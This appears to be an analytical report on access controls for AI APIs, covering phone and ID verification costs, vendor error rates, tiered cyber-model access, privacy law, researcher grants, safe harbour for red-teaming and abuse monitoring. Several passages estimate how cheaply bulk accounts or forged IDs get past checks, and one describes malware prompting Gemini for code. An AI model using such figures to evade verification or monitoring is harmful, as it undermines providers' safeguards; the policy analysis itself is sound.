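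| Price of the account | 20 RPD, 30 days | 20 RPD, 1 day | 40 RPM, 30 days | 40 RPM, 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 (UK average) | $167 | $5,000 | $0.06 | $1.74 |
| $0.26 (US average) | $433 | $13,000 | $0.15 | $4.51 |
| $4.93 (Japanese average) | $8,217 | $246,500 | $2.85 | $85.59 |

The 40 RPM tier allows 2,880 times as many requests as the 20 RPD tier, so a verified account on it would have to cost about $749 to match the 20 RPD tier's cost per request. That is far above any price in the Cambridge study.

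Few accounts will run at full speed. If an account on the 40 RPM tier makes only two requests a minute, the cost rises from $0.15 to about $3 per million requests. That is still a small sum for anyone who can use a million answers commercially.

By the same formula, a host that closes abusive accounts after one day instead of 30 makes each request 30 times as expensive, a bigger increase than switching from US to Japanese numbers. On a generous tier, though, even an account that lasts one day is cheap for the access it provides.

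The estimate leaves out the price of email addresses, the labour of signing up and any other checks, so the true cost is higher. It also has little bearing on someone who needs only a few answers and can use their own phone for free, although the number then gives investigators a lead.

### When free use is worth more than the check

Some hosts state the cash value of their free credit, which makes the incentive easier to see. Cloudflare's free allowance is worth 11 cents a day, so it would repay a 26-cent verification on the third day. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes merchants who register Anthropic accounts in bulk to collect a $5 free credit, and whose suppliers include phone-verification vendors. That credit is worth about 19 times the average price of a US verification code.

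Larger credits leave more room for profit. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* (July 2026) describes a reseller that said it used accounts with $100 of bonus credit from Amazon's cloud and charged customers 5–15% of the official price. At those rates, each credit would bring in $5 to $15. The accounts may cost the reseller much more than a phone code, since cloud companies often ask for a payment card too, but that revenue can cover the cost of passing several checks.

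Okta also counted more than 105,000 automated sign-up attempts over three years at an AI video company with a free trial. Okta sells protection against such sign-ups, so it benefits if the problem looks serious, and the figure covers attempts, not successful registrations. Still, these cases suggest that a phone check deters bulk registration only when passing it costs more than the free use is worth.

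### The dispute on NVIDIA's forum

NVIDIA combines a phone check with the 40 RPM limit, and in spring 2026 its users argued over whether the check was working. In the thread *Bot farms are ruining build.nvidia.com. Please save this platform*, the developer eess51559 complained of "absolutely insane" queues whenever NVIDIA added a popular model such as GLM 5.1, and blamed people who registered hundreds of accounts with fake email addresses. The developer proposed a cap of one to three accounts per phone number as "The Root Fix". Other proposals were a limit of about 2,000 requests a day on popular models, a global limit of 5 to 10 RPM, and limits by IP address.

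One participant said the phone check was "already pretty strict" and that people were buying burner phones to pass it. They supported limits by IP address but warned of false positives and surveillance. Another thought such limits would hurt people who shared a neighbourhood with an abuser, while abusers could easily change their IP address. Several objected to a lower limit on requests per minute because they send prompts in parallel to compare models or test an app with many users, while others backed every proposal.

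These are users' impressions, and nobody in the thread had figures on how many accounts were fake. Mass registration could cause long queues, but so could thousands of real developers trying a new model on the same day. An NVIDIA staff member, Aharpster, promised to pass on the suggestions but didn't say which explanation was right.

The formula can be used to compare the proposed fixes. At 26 cents per verification, a hundred accounts cost $26 and have a combined limit of 4,000 requests a minute. Reducing the cap from three accounts per number to one would at most triple the cost of each request, while reducing the limit from 57,600 requests a day to 2,000 would make each request about 29 times as expensive for someone running accounts at full speed. The daily limit would raise that person's costs far more than the developer's "Root Fix", and most people testing an app would never reach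 it.

NVIDIA has also had trouble getting users through the check. In *Account Access & Verification Update*, Aharpster acknowledged that verification had been "challenging for both the community and NVIDIA" and said the company could not be open about its fixes. Users replied that codes never arrived, or that NVIDIA's site rejected their number on the first attempt for exceeding its limits.

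## When do providers ask for government identification?

Providers ask for a passport or other government ID mainly when a customer wants something they restrict, or when an account looks suspicious. No free API tier described so far appears to require one at sign-up. OpenAI and Anthropic have the best-documented schemes, and each company checks only some of its users.

Government IDs are harder to get in bulk than phone numbers, because most people have only a few and a forgery has to pass inspection. They also reveal a name, a date of birth and often a nationality, so honest users give up more privacy.

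### How a document check works

AI companies generally hire a specialist vendor to check identification. Anthropic uses Persona Identities, and OpenAI users reported in 2025 that they were sent to the same company. The user photographs the document. Software finds the edges of the card, reads the text and any barcode, and cuts out the portrait. It then looks for signs of forgery, such as a barcode that doesn't match the printed text. The vendor may also compare the details with official databases, according to a description a user copied into the OpenAI forum thread *OpenAI Non-Announcement*.

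Next the user takes a selfie or a short video. A liveness check tests whether the camera is pointing at a living person rather than a photograph, mask or screen, and a face matcher compares the selfie with the portrait on the ID. The company may also screen the name against sanctions or fraud lists before deciding whether to accept the applicant.

Glare can ruin the photo of an ID, and a good forgery can pass as genuine. A person wearing a mask can pass the liveness check. Face-matching software can mistake one person for another who looks similar, and name screening can wrongly flag someone with a common name.

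The best public data on error rates comes from the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), a series of tests that the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ran in Maryland. The data covers every step except list screening. In the document test, seven systems judged genuine identity documents from Maryland and California and fakes from a government laboratory. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that five systems accepted too many fakes to meet the department's minimum standard, and four rejected too many genuine documents. One rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of the fakes.

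Face matching went better, with ten of 16 systems meeting every minimum standard in a DHS test with 1,632 volunteers, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Three others failed to match more than half of the genuine users. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that the median system's false match rate was 11 times higher when the impostor was demographically similar to the person on the document. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* found that the effectiveness of liveness checks varied widely between products.

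Most vendors took part under aliases, and those that later identified themselves had good results to advertise. The table shows four that identified themselves, with figures from the two reports above and from Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*.

| Vendor | Step | Fakes or impostors accepted | Genuine documents or users rejected |
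|---|---|---|---|
| Microblink | Document | 0.88% | 3.15% |
| Incode | Document | 13.79% | 0.6% |
| Identy.io | Liveness | 0% | 6% |
| Shufti | Face match | Under 0.01%; 0.02% for similar people | Under 0.68% |

The steps guard against different kinds of fraud. Someone who puts their own photograph on a forged licence will pass the liveness check and the face match, so only the document check can stop them. Someone with a stolen licence passes the document check but has to fool the other two. On these figures, the forged licence is more likely to succeed.

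Anthropic gives users several attempts, which also helps forgers. If each attempt were independent, a fake would get past Incode's product within three tries 36% of the time, and past Microblink's 2.6% of the time. These are upper estimates, because a system that detects a flaw once will probably detect it again. Strict checks also reject genuine documents. If one submitted document in a hundred were forged, about three-quarters of the documents that Microblink's system rejected would be genuine.

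DHS had tested 12 systems for checking identity documents in an earlier round but withheld the figures to avoid helping fraudsters. A DHS official called the error rates "quite large", according to Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans*. Results depended on which state had issued the document and which phone took the picture. The department recommended choosing systems with error rates below 10%, and Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* notes that US federal identity guidelines now include that advice. Incode's product would not meet that threshold on forgeries.

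None of this applies directly to Persona. If Persona took part, its results are not public. Also, no document check can catch a person who verifies an account with their own passport and then sells the account.

### OpenAI's organization verification

In April 2025, OpenAI introduced a status called Verified Organization, which can apply to a single developer's account. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI wants your ID before you access its future APIs*, reported that customers originally needed a government-issued ID from a country that OpenAI's API supports, that one ID could verify only one organization every 90 days, and that some organizations would not qualify. OpenAI said it added the check because "a small minority of developers" deliberately broke its usage policies. Gülen suggested that the company also wanted to prevent the theft of intellectual property.

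Singh (2025), in *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models*, quoted OpenAI's promise that verification would unlock its "most advanced models". Users soon found that these included the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. According to *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, without verifying, customers in OpenAI's three lowest paid usage tiers could not call either model by API, and customers in the top two tiers could call them but could not stream summaries of their reasoning. About a week later, OpenAI also required verification for its image generator, gpt-image-1. A forum post, *Announcement* (2025), also described an exemption for the top two tiers, but its poster later marked that information as out of date.

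OpenAI's current rules are broader and stricter on repeat use. The November 2026 version of OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* says the company may ask for verification before a customer can use certain products, features, models or programmes, but doesn't list them. An individual can now verify only one account or organization, and further attempts may lead to blocked access. Huxiu's *OpenAI与Anthropic要求用户验证身份，AI匿名时代终结* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, still gave the 90-day rule in June, so OpenAI probably tightened it after that. Under the old rule, one passport could verify five organizations within a year, on days 0, 90, 180, 270 and 360. Verifying five this way now requires five people or five convincing forgeries.

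OpenAI has also added a verification process for businesses. The applicant supplies the company's legal name, address and activities. OpenAI may also ask for a tax or registration number, official documents and proof that the applicant has authority to act for the company. It may check these against public registers and run what it calls "compliance or risk screening". Company documents provide less information than a passport about who will write the prompts. Some products require the business check, some the identity check and some both, while advertisers need only the business check.

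When OpenAI refuses to verify a customer's identity, its staff cannot manually overturn the decision or explain it. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, one user complained of this after the verification vendor had accepted their document. Customers who are refused keep their existing access.

This scheme rarely affects people who use OpenAI for free. In April 2025 users found that they needed a payment method on file before they could start verification, and the models that required it were paid. Free users of ChatGPT can face a separate age check. Huxiu reports that since January 2026 OpenAI has used a model to predict from users' behaviour whether they are minors. An adult misclassified as a minor can upload an ID and a live selfie, and OpenAI receives only confirmation that the person is an adult.

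### Anthropic's checks through Persona

Anthropic began asking some Claude users for identification in April 2026. It said it was introducing the check for "a few use cases", and that users might see a prompt when they opened certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", or as part of other safety and compliance measures. A spokesperson tied the check to activity that suggested fraud or abuse, according to Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026). TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access 'certain capabilities'* described a broader requirement, telling readers that they would soon need ID to use the service.

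By late August, Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* also covered businesses. A representative gives the organization's name, address and registration number and shows their own photo ID.

Anthropic's new privacy policy took effect on 8 July 2026. In *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the company says it may ask users to confirm their age or identity. According to PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts*, the data involved can include an image of the identity document, its number, a photo or video of the face, and a "facial geometry template" (measurements that software uses to recognise someone).

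After the change drew criticism, Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman said it applied to a small subset of accounts that the company had flagged but not banned, and gave their owners a way to appeal, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users*. The Miami Herald pointed out that the written terms are broader, since they include the routine integrity checks. Both can be accurate, because Aciman described how Anthropic meant to use the check, not everything the policy allows. The company could ask many more people for identification without rewriting its terms.

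The July policy covers Anthropic's consumer accounts, including free ones, but not its Developer Platform, where customers use the API. A person chatting with Claude for free may therefore have to show a passport. However, Anthropic's help page does not limit the checks to consumer accounts, so Anthropic could presumably ask API customers for the same identification under other terms.

Persona collects and holds the images. Anthropic can view them through Persona's system, for example to review an appeal, but says it does not copy or store them. Anthropic is the "data controller", meaning it decides how long to keep the data and what to do with it.

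### Stricter checks for riskier capabilities

OpenAI matches its checks on users to the danger most closely in cybersecurity. An owner's security team and an attacker may send identical requests to find and exploit a flaw in the owner's program. Under its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, now called Daybreak, OpenAI relaxes its models' restrictions for approved people and organizations.

The programme already had three levels in June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*: ordinary GPT-5.5, the same model with "more precise safeguards" for verified defenders, and a specialised version called GPT-5.5-Cyber. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) renamed the upper levels Blue and Red and introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber. The last column of the table gives the share of advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits, that each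 model completed in OpenAI's internal test.

| Level | Access in November 2026 | Who can apply | Advanced requests completed, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | General models with normal safeguards | No application | 1.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Blue | Fewer refusals on some general models, such as GPT-6 Sol | Individuals and organizations | 2.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Red | Specialised cyber models; fewer refusals on the strongest general models | Organizations | 95.0% (GPT-5.6-Cyber) |

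Blue barely changes that score because it removes only the filters that OpenAI runs around the model, which sometimes block ordinary defensive work such as analysing malware. The model itself has also learned to refuse the most dangerous requests, and OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse fewer of them. Capability therefore increases most at Red, where OpenAI's requirements are also strictest. To use GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's strongest cyber model, an organization needs further approval and must send its API requests from approved internet addresses.

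An individual who wants Blue must be at least 18, live in a supported region, pay for an eligible plan and verify their identity. They also need a physical security key, a small device that proves at sign-in that its holder is present. OpenAI gave existing individual users until 1 October 2026 to meet the account-security rules. The ID check establishes only who applied, while the key blocks anyone who has stolen or bought the password but doesn't have the device. An owner who wants to sell access can still hand over the key too.

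OpenAI also considers the intended use, monitors what approved users do and makes them agree not to resell access. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a separate partner scheme in which security companies use the models on their clients' behalf without passing on access.

OpenAI told some Blue users to verify again after it corrected a technical issue in its verification system, and it removed their access in the meantime. It apologised but did not say whether the fault had let in anyone who should have failed. The completion rates don't show this either, because they measure how readily the models help, not how well OpenAI screens users.

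Most customers never need an exploit, so graded access spares them from handing over a document and lets OpenAI spend more effort on the few who do than it could if it checked everyone. Free users are limited to the standard level, since individual access to Blue requires a paid plan.

### The privacy objection

The main concern users raised with OpenAI in *OpenAI Non-Announcement* was that a face, unlike a password, cannot be changed after a leak. They worried that Persona could be hacked, go bankrupt or pass data to its own contractors. Tanya Chib, a technology lawyer quoted by PPC Land, objected that most Claude users would not notice that a company they had never heard of was processing their biometric data.

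Anthropic replies that it asks for the minimum it needs, does not train models on the documents or use them for marketing, and encrypts the data. Its vendors may use the data only for verification and fraud prevention. In the April and June 2026 versions of its help page, which Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* preserves, Anthropic said Persona must delete the data in line with retention limits Anthropic had set. The August version omits that sentence and refers to "fraud prevention partners" in the plural. Persona's contract may still contain the duty, but the page no longer mentions it. Even the earlier wording gave no number of days, as ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* observed.

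Similar data has leaked elsewhere. In June 2024 the news site 404 Media reported that AU10TIX, an identity-verification vendor, had left an administrator's login details exposed online for more than a year. The login gave access to a system with links to images of people's identity documents. AU10TIX said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the data. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that an attacker had compromised a customer-service contractor and might have obtained ID photos from about 70,000 users. The contractor had used the photos to review appeals about users' ages. Neither case involved Persona, but the second shows that ID images can leak from the appeals process as well as from the verification vendor.

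The law on keeping such data depends on where the user lives. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to biometric data used to identify someone. It also forbids keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires, but sets no fixed period. Chib argues that Anthropic's reliance on consent is doubtful under the GDPR, because consent is valid only if people can refuse without being worse off, and Anthropic doesn't explain in its policy what happens to those who refuse. Anthropic also lists other legal grounds, including its legitimate interests and legal obligations.

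Illinois has a more specific law, the Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires companies to publish a retention schedule and to destroy face-geometry data once its purpose is met or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. People can sue companies that violate it.

One participant in *OpenAI Non-Announcement* claimed that OpenAI's check broke an Oregon law on scanning driving licences, but the text they quoted is less clear. It restricts "swiping" a licence through a device that reads the barcode or magnetic strip, but allows this to verify the identity of a customer who does not pay in cash. In that case the business may not store or share what it reads. A court would have to decide whether photographing a licence with a phone counts as swiping.

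Persona holds the verification data, but Anthropic will disclose it when a valid legal process requires it, so investigators can obtain it. A company can also learn more from an identity document than it set out to check. *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (Tech Times UK, 2026) describes Russian passport holders, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, who reported being suspended after verifying their identity. Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the reason.

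### Proving one fact without the rest

To stop one person from opening hundreds of free accounts, a host only needs to know that each account belongs to a different person, not what anyone's name is. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues described a tool for this in *Personhood Credentials* (2024). A trusted issuer, such as a government, checks once that an applicant is a real person who has not already received a credential. They then keep the credential on their phone.

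To join a service, the phone produces a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of cryptography that shows a statement to be true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is "I hold a valid credential". The phone also calculates a pseudonym, and a common way to do this is:

pseudonym = F(the user's secret, the service's name)

F gives the same result whenever the inputs are the same, and nobody can recover the secret from the result. If a user returns to NVIDIA with a new email address, NVIDIA sees the same pseudonym and can enforce its limit or an earlier ban. Google sees a different pseudonym for that user, and the companies cannot match the two pseudonyms even if the issuer helps.

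This would cap the number of accounts one person can open. The cap rises with the number of issuers a host accepts, because someone could get a credential from each. People can also sell or lend their credentials, and a poor person's credential may be cheap to rent. A corrupt issuer could create credentials for people who don't exist. Most issuers would still have to check documents or biometrics at the start, with error rates like those DHS measured. They would also gain power over who can take part online.

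The largest attempt so far is World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It photographs people's irises to make sure nobody enrols twice, and it had enrolled more than ten million people by 2025. Privacy regulators have resisted it, and in March 2024 Spain's regulator ordered it to stop collecting data in the country.

Other systems prove a single attribute, such as being over 18. In a mobile driving licence, the issuer signs a scrambled version of each field, and the user reveals only the fields that a service needs. A signature shown more than once can be used to track the user, but zero-knowledge proofs avoid this problem. Google announced in 2025 that it would use such proofs for age checks in Google Wallet, and the European Commission has published a design for an age-verification app with the same aim.

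OpenAI and Anthropic both accept only physical cards in their identity checks, not digital or mobile licences. A user who only has to prove that they are a real adult must therefore also reveal their name and date of birth. An anonymous credential would suit checks meant to prevent bulk accounts on a free tier, but it would suit Daybreak less well because OpenAI wants to know whom to hold responsible there.

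## Who is kept out by limits and checks?

People who intend no harm can fail a check because they lack a phone number or a passport, or because a host rejects the one they have. Those who pass may still find the free quota too small for their work. Surveys count how many people lack phones, bank accounts or documents, but no one appears to have measured how many would-be API users each requirement excludes.

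### Who lacks what

Country rules exclude people regardless of what documents they hold. Anthropic explains in *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* that it can't provide API access where Claude is not officially available, even to researchers. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches "AI for Science" grant program*, the company's science grants exclude applicants from countries including China, Russia and Iran. About a fifth of the world's population lives in those three countries, including many programmers who own a phone, a bank card and a passport. Country rules may well exclude more people with the skills to use an API than any other rule does.

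Phone checks probably exclude fewer people than phone ownership figures suggest, because someone who is offline can't use an API anyway. The UN's telecommunication agency, ITU (2026), estimates that 84% of people aged 10 and over own a mobile phone, with more than 95% in high-income countries and 57% in low-income ones. But only 32% of people in low-income countries use the internet. The gap is similar in Africa, where 66% of people owned a phone in 2025 and 36% were online, according to ITU's *Over four in five people worldwide own a mobile phone* (2025).

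A phone check mainly affects people who get online without a number of their own, such as children who use a parent's phone. One number can verify only three OpenAI accounts, so if a family of five shared a phone, two of them could not verify an account. Women are 10% less likely than men to own a phone.

Several free tiers need no payment card, but people who have one can get much more access. OpenRouter, for example, gives a higher daily limit to people who buy credit. The World Bank reports that 79% of adults, and 75% of those in low- and middle-income economies, have a financial account. Those figures include mobile money accounts, which don't necessarily come with a card that works online, so fewer people probably have a usable card. The Better Than Cash Alliance, which promotes digital payments, reports that only 42% of adults in low- and middle-income countries paid a merchant digitally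 in the survey year.

More than 800 million people have no official proof of identity, according to the World Bank's *Global progress in identification*, and over half are children whose births were never registered. Nearly every adult in most regions has some form of ID, but the share is about 80% in Sub-Saharan Africa and below 70% in nine countries. Biometric Update's *Major financial inclusion progress made since 2011, World Bank says* reports that the usual obstacles are the cost of a document and the journey to get it. Lack of ID matters less for free API tiers, which don't appear to require it at sign-up, than for the restricted models and flagged accounts described earlier.

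Identity checks also need a camera that can take a clear picture of a card and a face. BusinessDay's *Mobile-phone technology powers saving surge in developing economies* cites World Bank figures showing that 86% of adults own a phone but only 68% have a smartphone. About one phone owner in five can therefore receive a code but has no smartphone to take the photographs. A laptop's webcam might work instead, and most people who write programs presumably have a computer.

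By the World Bank's figures, 14% of adults have no mobile phone and 21% have no financial account, but adding these percentages together would count many people twice. The share of adults who lack at least one of the two is between 21%, if everyone without a phone also lacks an account, and 35%, if the groups don't overlap. It is probably nearer 21%, because poverty contributes to both. Lacking ID can also directly prevent someone from getting a phone number, since about 41% of adults without ID say they cannot buy a SIM card.

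All these surveys describe the general population. People who want to call a language model from a program are a small and unusual group, probably much better equipped than most people.

### Refused with the right documents

Some people meet the host's requirements and still can't get access. On NVIDIA's Chinese forum, a user in mainland China described trying to verify a phone number to generate a free API key. The site displayed a message that the number had "exceeded limits", although the user had never registered it with NVIDIA. In the post, *"exceeded limits" on first verification attempt*, the user asked NVIDIA to approve the number manually, and no answer appears below it. Someone else may have already used the number, since carriers reassign old ones, or NVIDIA's counter may have been faulty.

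OpenAI's refusals can be harder to get past, because a customer may have only one attempt. The customer who started the thread *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI* was a US citizen living in California and, by their own account, on the company's highest usage tier. The verification vendor accepted their document on 8 August 2025, but OpenAI then refused access without giving a reason or a chance to retry, and the customer began moving projects to competitors. The vendor evidently checks only whether the document is genuine, and OpenAI decides separately whether to give the customer access. The customer argued that this broke California privacy law and other laws, but the thread doesn't show that any regulator or court considered the claim.

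Another subscriber failed the check after mistakenly photographing their ID as it appeared on a screen, which someone using a stolen image might also do. A reply in *Requesting Staff Assistance* said that they could not retry and that the only way to try again was to create a new organization or account. That advice is now out of date, since OpenAI limits each person to one verified account or organization. Even when the advice was good, following it required an honest customer to do what the checks are meant to discourage.

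These are individual cases, and they can't show how often refusals happen. People who pass a check in two minutes rarely write about it.

Whether users can appeal depends on why they were kept out. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, researchers who believe they were suspended by mistake can appeal through OpenAI's help centre, but a failed identity check is final. Some users flagged by Anthropic can appeal through its identity check, while NVIDIA can suspend free users at its sole discretion.

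### A test of 1,000 questions

Testers often evaluate a model by giving it a fixed set of questions and counting the correct answers. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so careful testers repeat the set. Five runs of 1,000 questions need 5,000 requests if each question needs one request and none fail. The table shows how long those requests take on the free tiers described earlier.

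| Free tier | Limit | One run | Five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Flash | 20 RPD | 50 days | 250 days |
| OpenRouter, no purchase | 50 RPD | 20 days | 100 days |
| Google, Flash-Lite | 500 RPD | 2 days | 10 days |
| OpenRouter, after buying $10 of credit | 1,000 RPD | 1 day | 5 days |
| NVIDIA | 40 RPM | 25 minutes | About 2 hours |

A student with 20 requests a day could shorten the test to 100 questions and ask each one once, which takes five days. The result would be much less precise. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the margin of error at the usual 95% level is roughly:

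margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For a model that scores 70%, the margin of error is 2.8 percentage points on a test with 1,000 questions and 9 points on a test with 100. The longer test could detect an improvement from 70% to 76%, but the shorter one could easily miss it.

A slow test may also outlast the model. GitHub gave its users a month's notice before closing its catalogue, and Google cut its quotas without notice. A researcher who starts a 250-day test cannot be sure that the same model will answer every question.

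Testing agents takes far more requests. If each task needs 50 requests, a run of 1,000 tasks takes 50,000. That is about 21 hours at 40 requests per minute and nearly seven years at 20 requests per day.

At 20 requests a day, a tester who keeps to one account would need about eight months to finish the 5,000-request test. Someone willing to break the rules could finish it in one day with 250 accounts. If each account needed one phone code at the average US price of 26 cents, the codes would cost $65.

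### Grants for researchers

OpenAI and Anthropic both offer free credit to researchers who need more than a free tier allows. OpenAI gives up to $1,000, valid for a year, to people with an active affiliation to a university, research organisation or research-oriented nonprofit. This requirement excludes self-taught researchers with no institution. According to its *Researcher Access Program application*, OpenAI encourages early-stage researchers to apply and is especially interested in those with little money or institutional support.

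OpenAI reviews applications four times a year and takes another four to six weeks to issue the credit. A student who just misses the March review waits until June for a decision and perhaps until August for the credit. Grant holders who are still on the free tier must also add a payment method before they can ask for a higher rate limit. OpenAI places a temporary $5 hold on the card and charges the usage to the grant, so they need a card even though they pay nothing.

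Anthropic's programme also gives $1,000, for research on AI safety and alignment (making AI systems behave as intended). The company reviews applications monthly, sometimes receives thousands in a week, and doesn't reply to unsuccessful applicants. Its help page doesn't list institutional affiliation as a condition, which makes the programme more promising for independent researchers.

Scientists in other fields have more generous options. The Decoder reported grants of up to $20,000 a month in API credit under Anthropic's AI for Science programme, subject to a biosecurity review. In August 2026 the company announced in *Expanding support for scientists* that it would offer 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions through the *Claude Team plan for scientists*, which is for academic and nonprofit groups. The head of a research group, known as the principal investigator, has to verify first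 and can then invite the other members. This makes access easy for a student in a participating laboratory, but someone working alone has nobody to invite them.

### Safe harbour for outside testers

Credit doesn't protect researchers from suspension. To find out whether a model will help with a crime, a tester has to ask it to, and the company may see only a user making forbidden requests. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws.) One artist investigating whether Midjourney's image generator copied existing work lost several accounts and hundreds of dollars in subscriptions. Midjourney also banned the artist's payment cards and email addresses, which made it hard to start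 again.

According to the paper, fear of suspension also changed what people studied. Some chose milder tests to avoid trouble, and many worked on Meta's Llama models, which they could download and attack without risking an account. Much of this comes from informal conversations among the paper's 23 authors and their colleagues. They acknowledge that their sample leaves out people who were deterred from this research altogether, so it could understate the problem.

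Their proposal combines a legal safe harbour with a technical one. Under the legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow its disclosure rules, for example by reporting flaws promptly and keeping the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. In the United States this would remove the threat of civil claims under computer access and copyright laws, though a company can't waive criminal liability. Under the technical safe harbour, which covers accounts, the company promises to make reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith research and to reinstate researchers it has wrongly suspended.

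An attacker can claim to be a researcher, and Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to tell them apart. A university or another trusted body could approve researchers in advance and give them access through its own API keys, taking responsibility for any misuse. Or an independent reviewer could examine suspensions afterwards and publish the criteria and outcomes. Prior approval gives more certainty, but it favours people whom an institution will vouch for, and a company could leave out its critics when choosing partners. Later review is open to anyone, but a researcher may lose weeks of work while waiting.

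OpenAI widened its own safe harbour to include academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the paper. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that still no major developer offered comprehensive protection. In January, HackerOne (2026), a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard commitment under which organisations promise not to take legal action over good-faith AI research and to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service. HackerOne's announcement doesn't mention account suspensions, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues a safe harbour should also cover. The same paper points out that developers could make such promises by contract without waiting for legislation.

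The two companies' research grants don't include this protection. OpenAI's grant holders remain bound by its usage policies. Anthropic applies its normal enforcement to grant holders and acts when an organisation's prompts break the rules too often. It offers exemptions, subject to company approval, to people who already work closely with one of its employees. It directs others who study jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) to its bug bounty, which pays for reported flaws. The exemption is practical because an employee can vouch for the researcher, but Longpre and colleagues warned about this kind of favouritism.

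Even invited evaluators typically have limited access, technical information and time, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* reports that OpenAI selects its own network of outside testers, some of whom contribute as little as five to ten hours a year.

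### Who should get the free capacity?

The simplest argument for keeping free access open is that it lets people practise building with a model before they can pay for it. That practice matters if, as ITU expects, connectivity and digital skills determine who benefits from AI. Free access also helps competition, because a small developer can compare several companies' models before committing to one. This benefit is limited where the host forbids production use, as NVIDIA does.

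The argument from outside scrutiny is better supported. Longpre and colleagues list many flaws that outside researchers found in released models, including weaknesses in languages with little training text. People who speak those languages are well placed to find such flaws, but many live in countries where phones, payment cards and identity documents are less common. Checks that exclude them therefore make outside testing worse.

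Free capacity is finite, and without checks most of it can go to whoever registers the most accounts. Suppose a host can serve a million free requests a day and divides them equally among active accounts. It has 10,000 honest users with one account each, and a few people who have registered another 20,000 accounts between them. Each honest user gets about 33 requests a day, and the bulk accounts take two-thirds of the total. If the host adds a check that stops all the bulk accounts but also excludes 10% of the honest users, the remaining 9,000 users get about 111 requests a day each and the 1,000 excluded users get none.

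Many people would accept that trade. It looks much worse if there are only 500 bulk accounts, because each honest user then gets 95 requests without the check. The check raises this to 111 but still shuts out 1,000 honest people. Whether the check is worthwhile depends on how many accounts are fake and how many honest people fail it, and hosts don't publish either number.

The example also overstates how well the check works, since real bulk buyers can pay for phone verification codes. The people the check excludes are more likely to be poor, and so less able to switch to a paid plan.

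A daily limit spreads capacity among users without requiring identity documents. Users on NVIDIA's forum proposed a cap of 2,000 requests a day, under which an honest evaluator could still finish a 5,000-request test on the third day.

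## What can a host see, and how does it look for abuse?

To tell an honest evaluator from a fraudster, a host has to look at what users send. This is called abuse monitoring. The large providers describe broadly the same sequence of stages, and each stage needs different data.

| Stage | Data the host needs | What the stage adds |
|---|---|---|
| Check on each request | The prompt and reply, while the model runs | Stops plainly forbidden requests |
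| Stored logs | Prompts, replies and risk scores from past weeks | Shows one account trying many wordings |
| Links between accounts | Network addresses, phone numbers, payment details, similar prompts | Shows one person using many accounts |
| Human review | The flagged text and its context | Corrects the software's mistakes |
| Warning, slowdown or ban | An account or user identifier to act against | Stops or delays the user |

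### From one request to a pattern

OpenAI began sorting API requests by risk when it released GPT-5. If a user may be breaking the rules, the company can hold back the reply while it runs further checks, and the user receives nothing if the request fails those checks. Google's *Additional usage policies* describes automated scans of Gemini API traffic for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content.

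These checks need no stored data, but they miss requests that are harmful only in context. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes HONESTCUE, malware that prompts Gemini for a short piece of code and uses it to install a second malicious program. The group concluded that the prompt would probably not look malicious to anyone who didn't know that malware had sent it.

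The host can get some of that context from its logs. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and they can include prompts, replies and the results of its risk checks. Google keeps prompts and outputs for 55 days. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives 30 days as the standard retention period for API data. All three can keep some material longer, for example when the law requires it.

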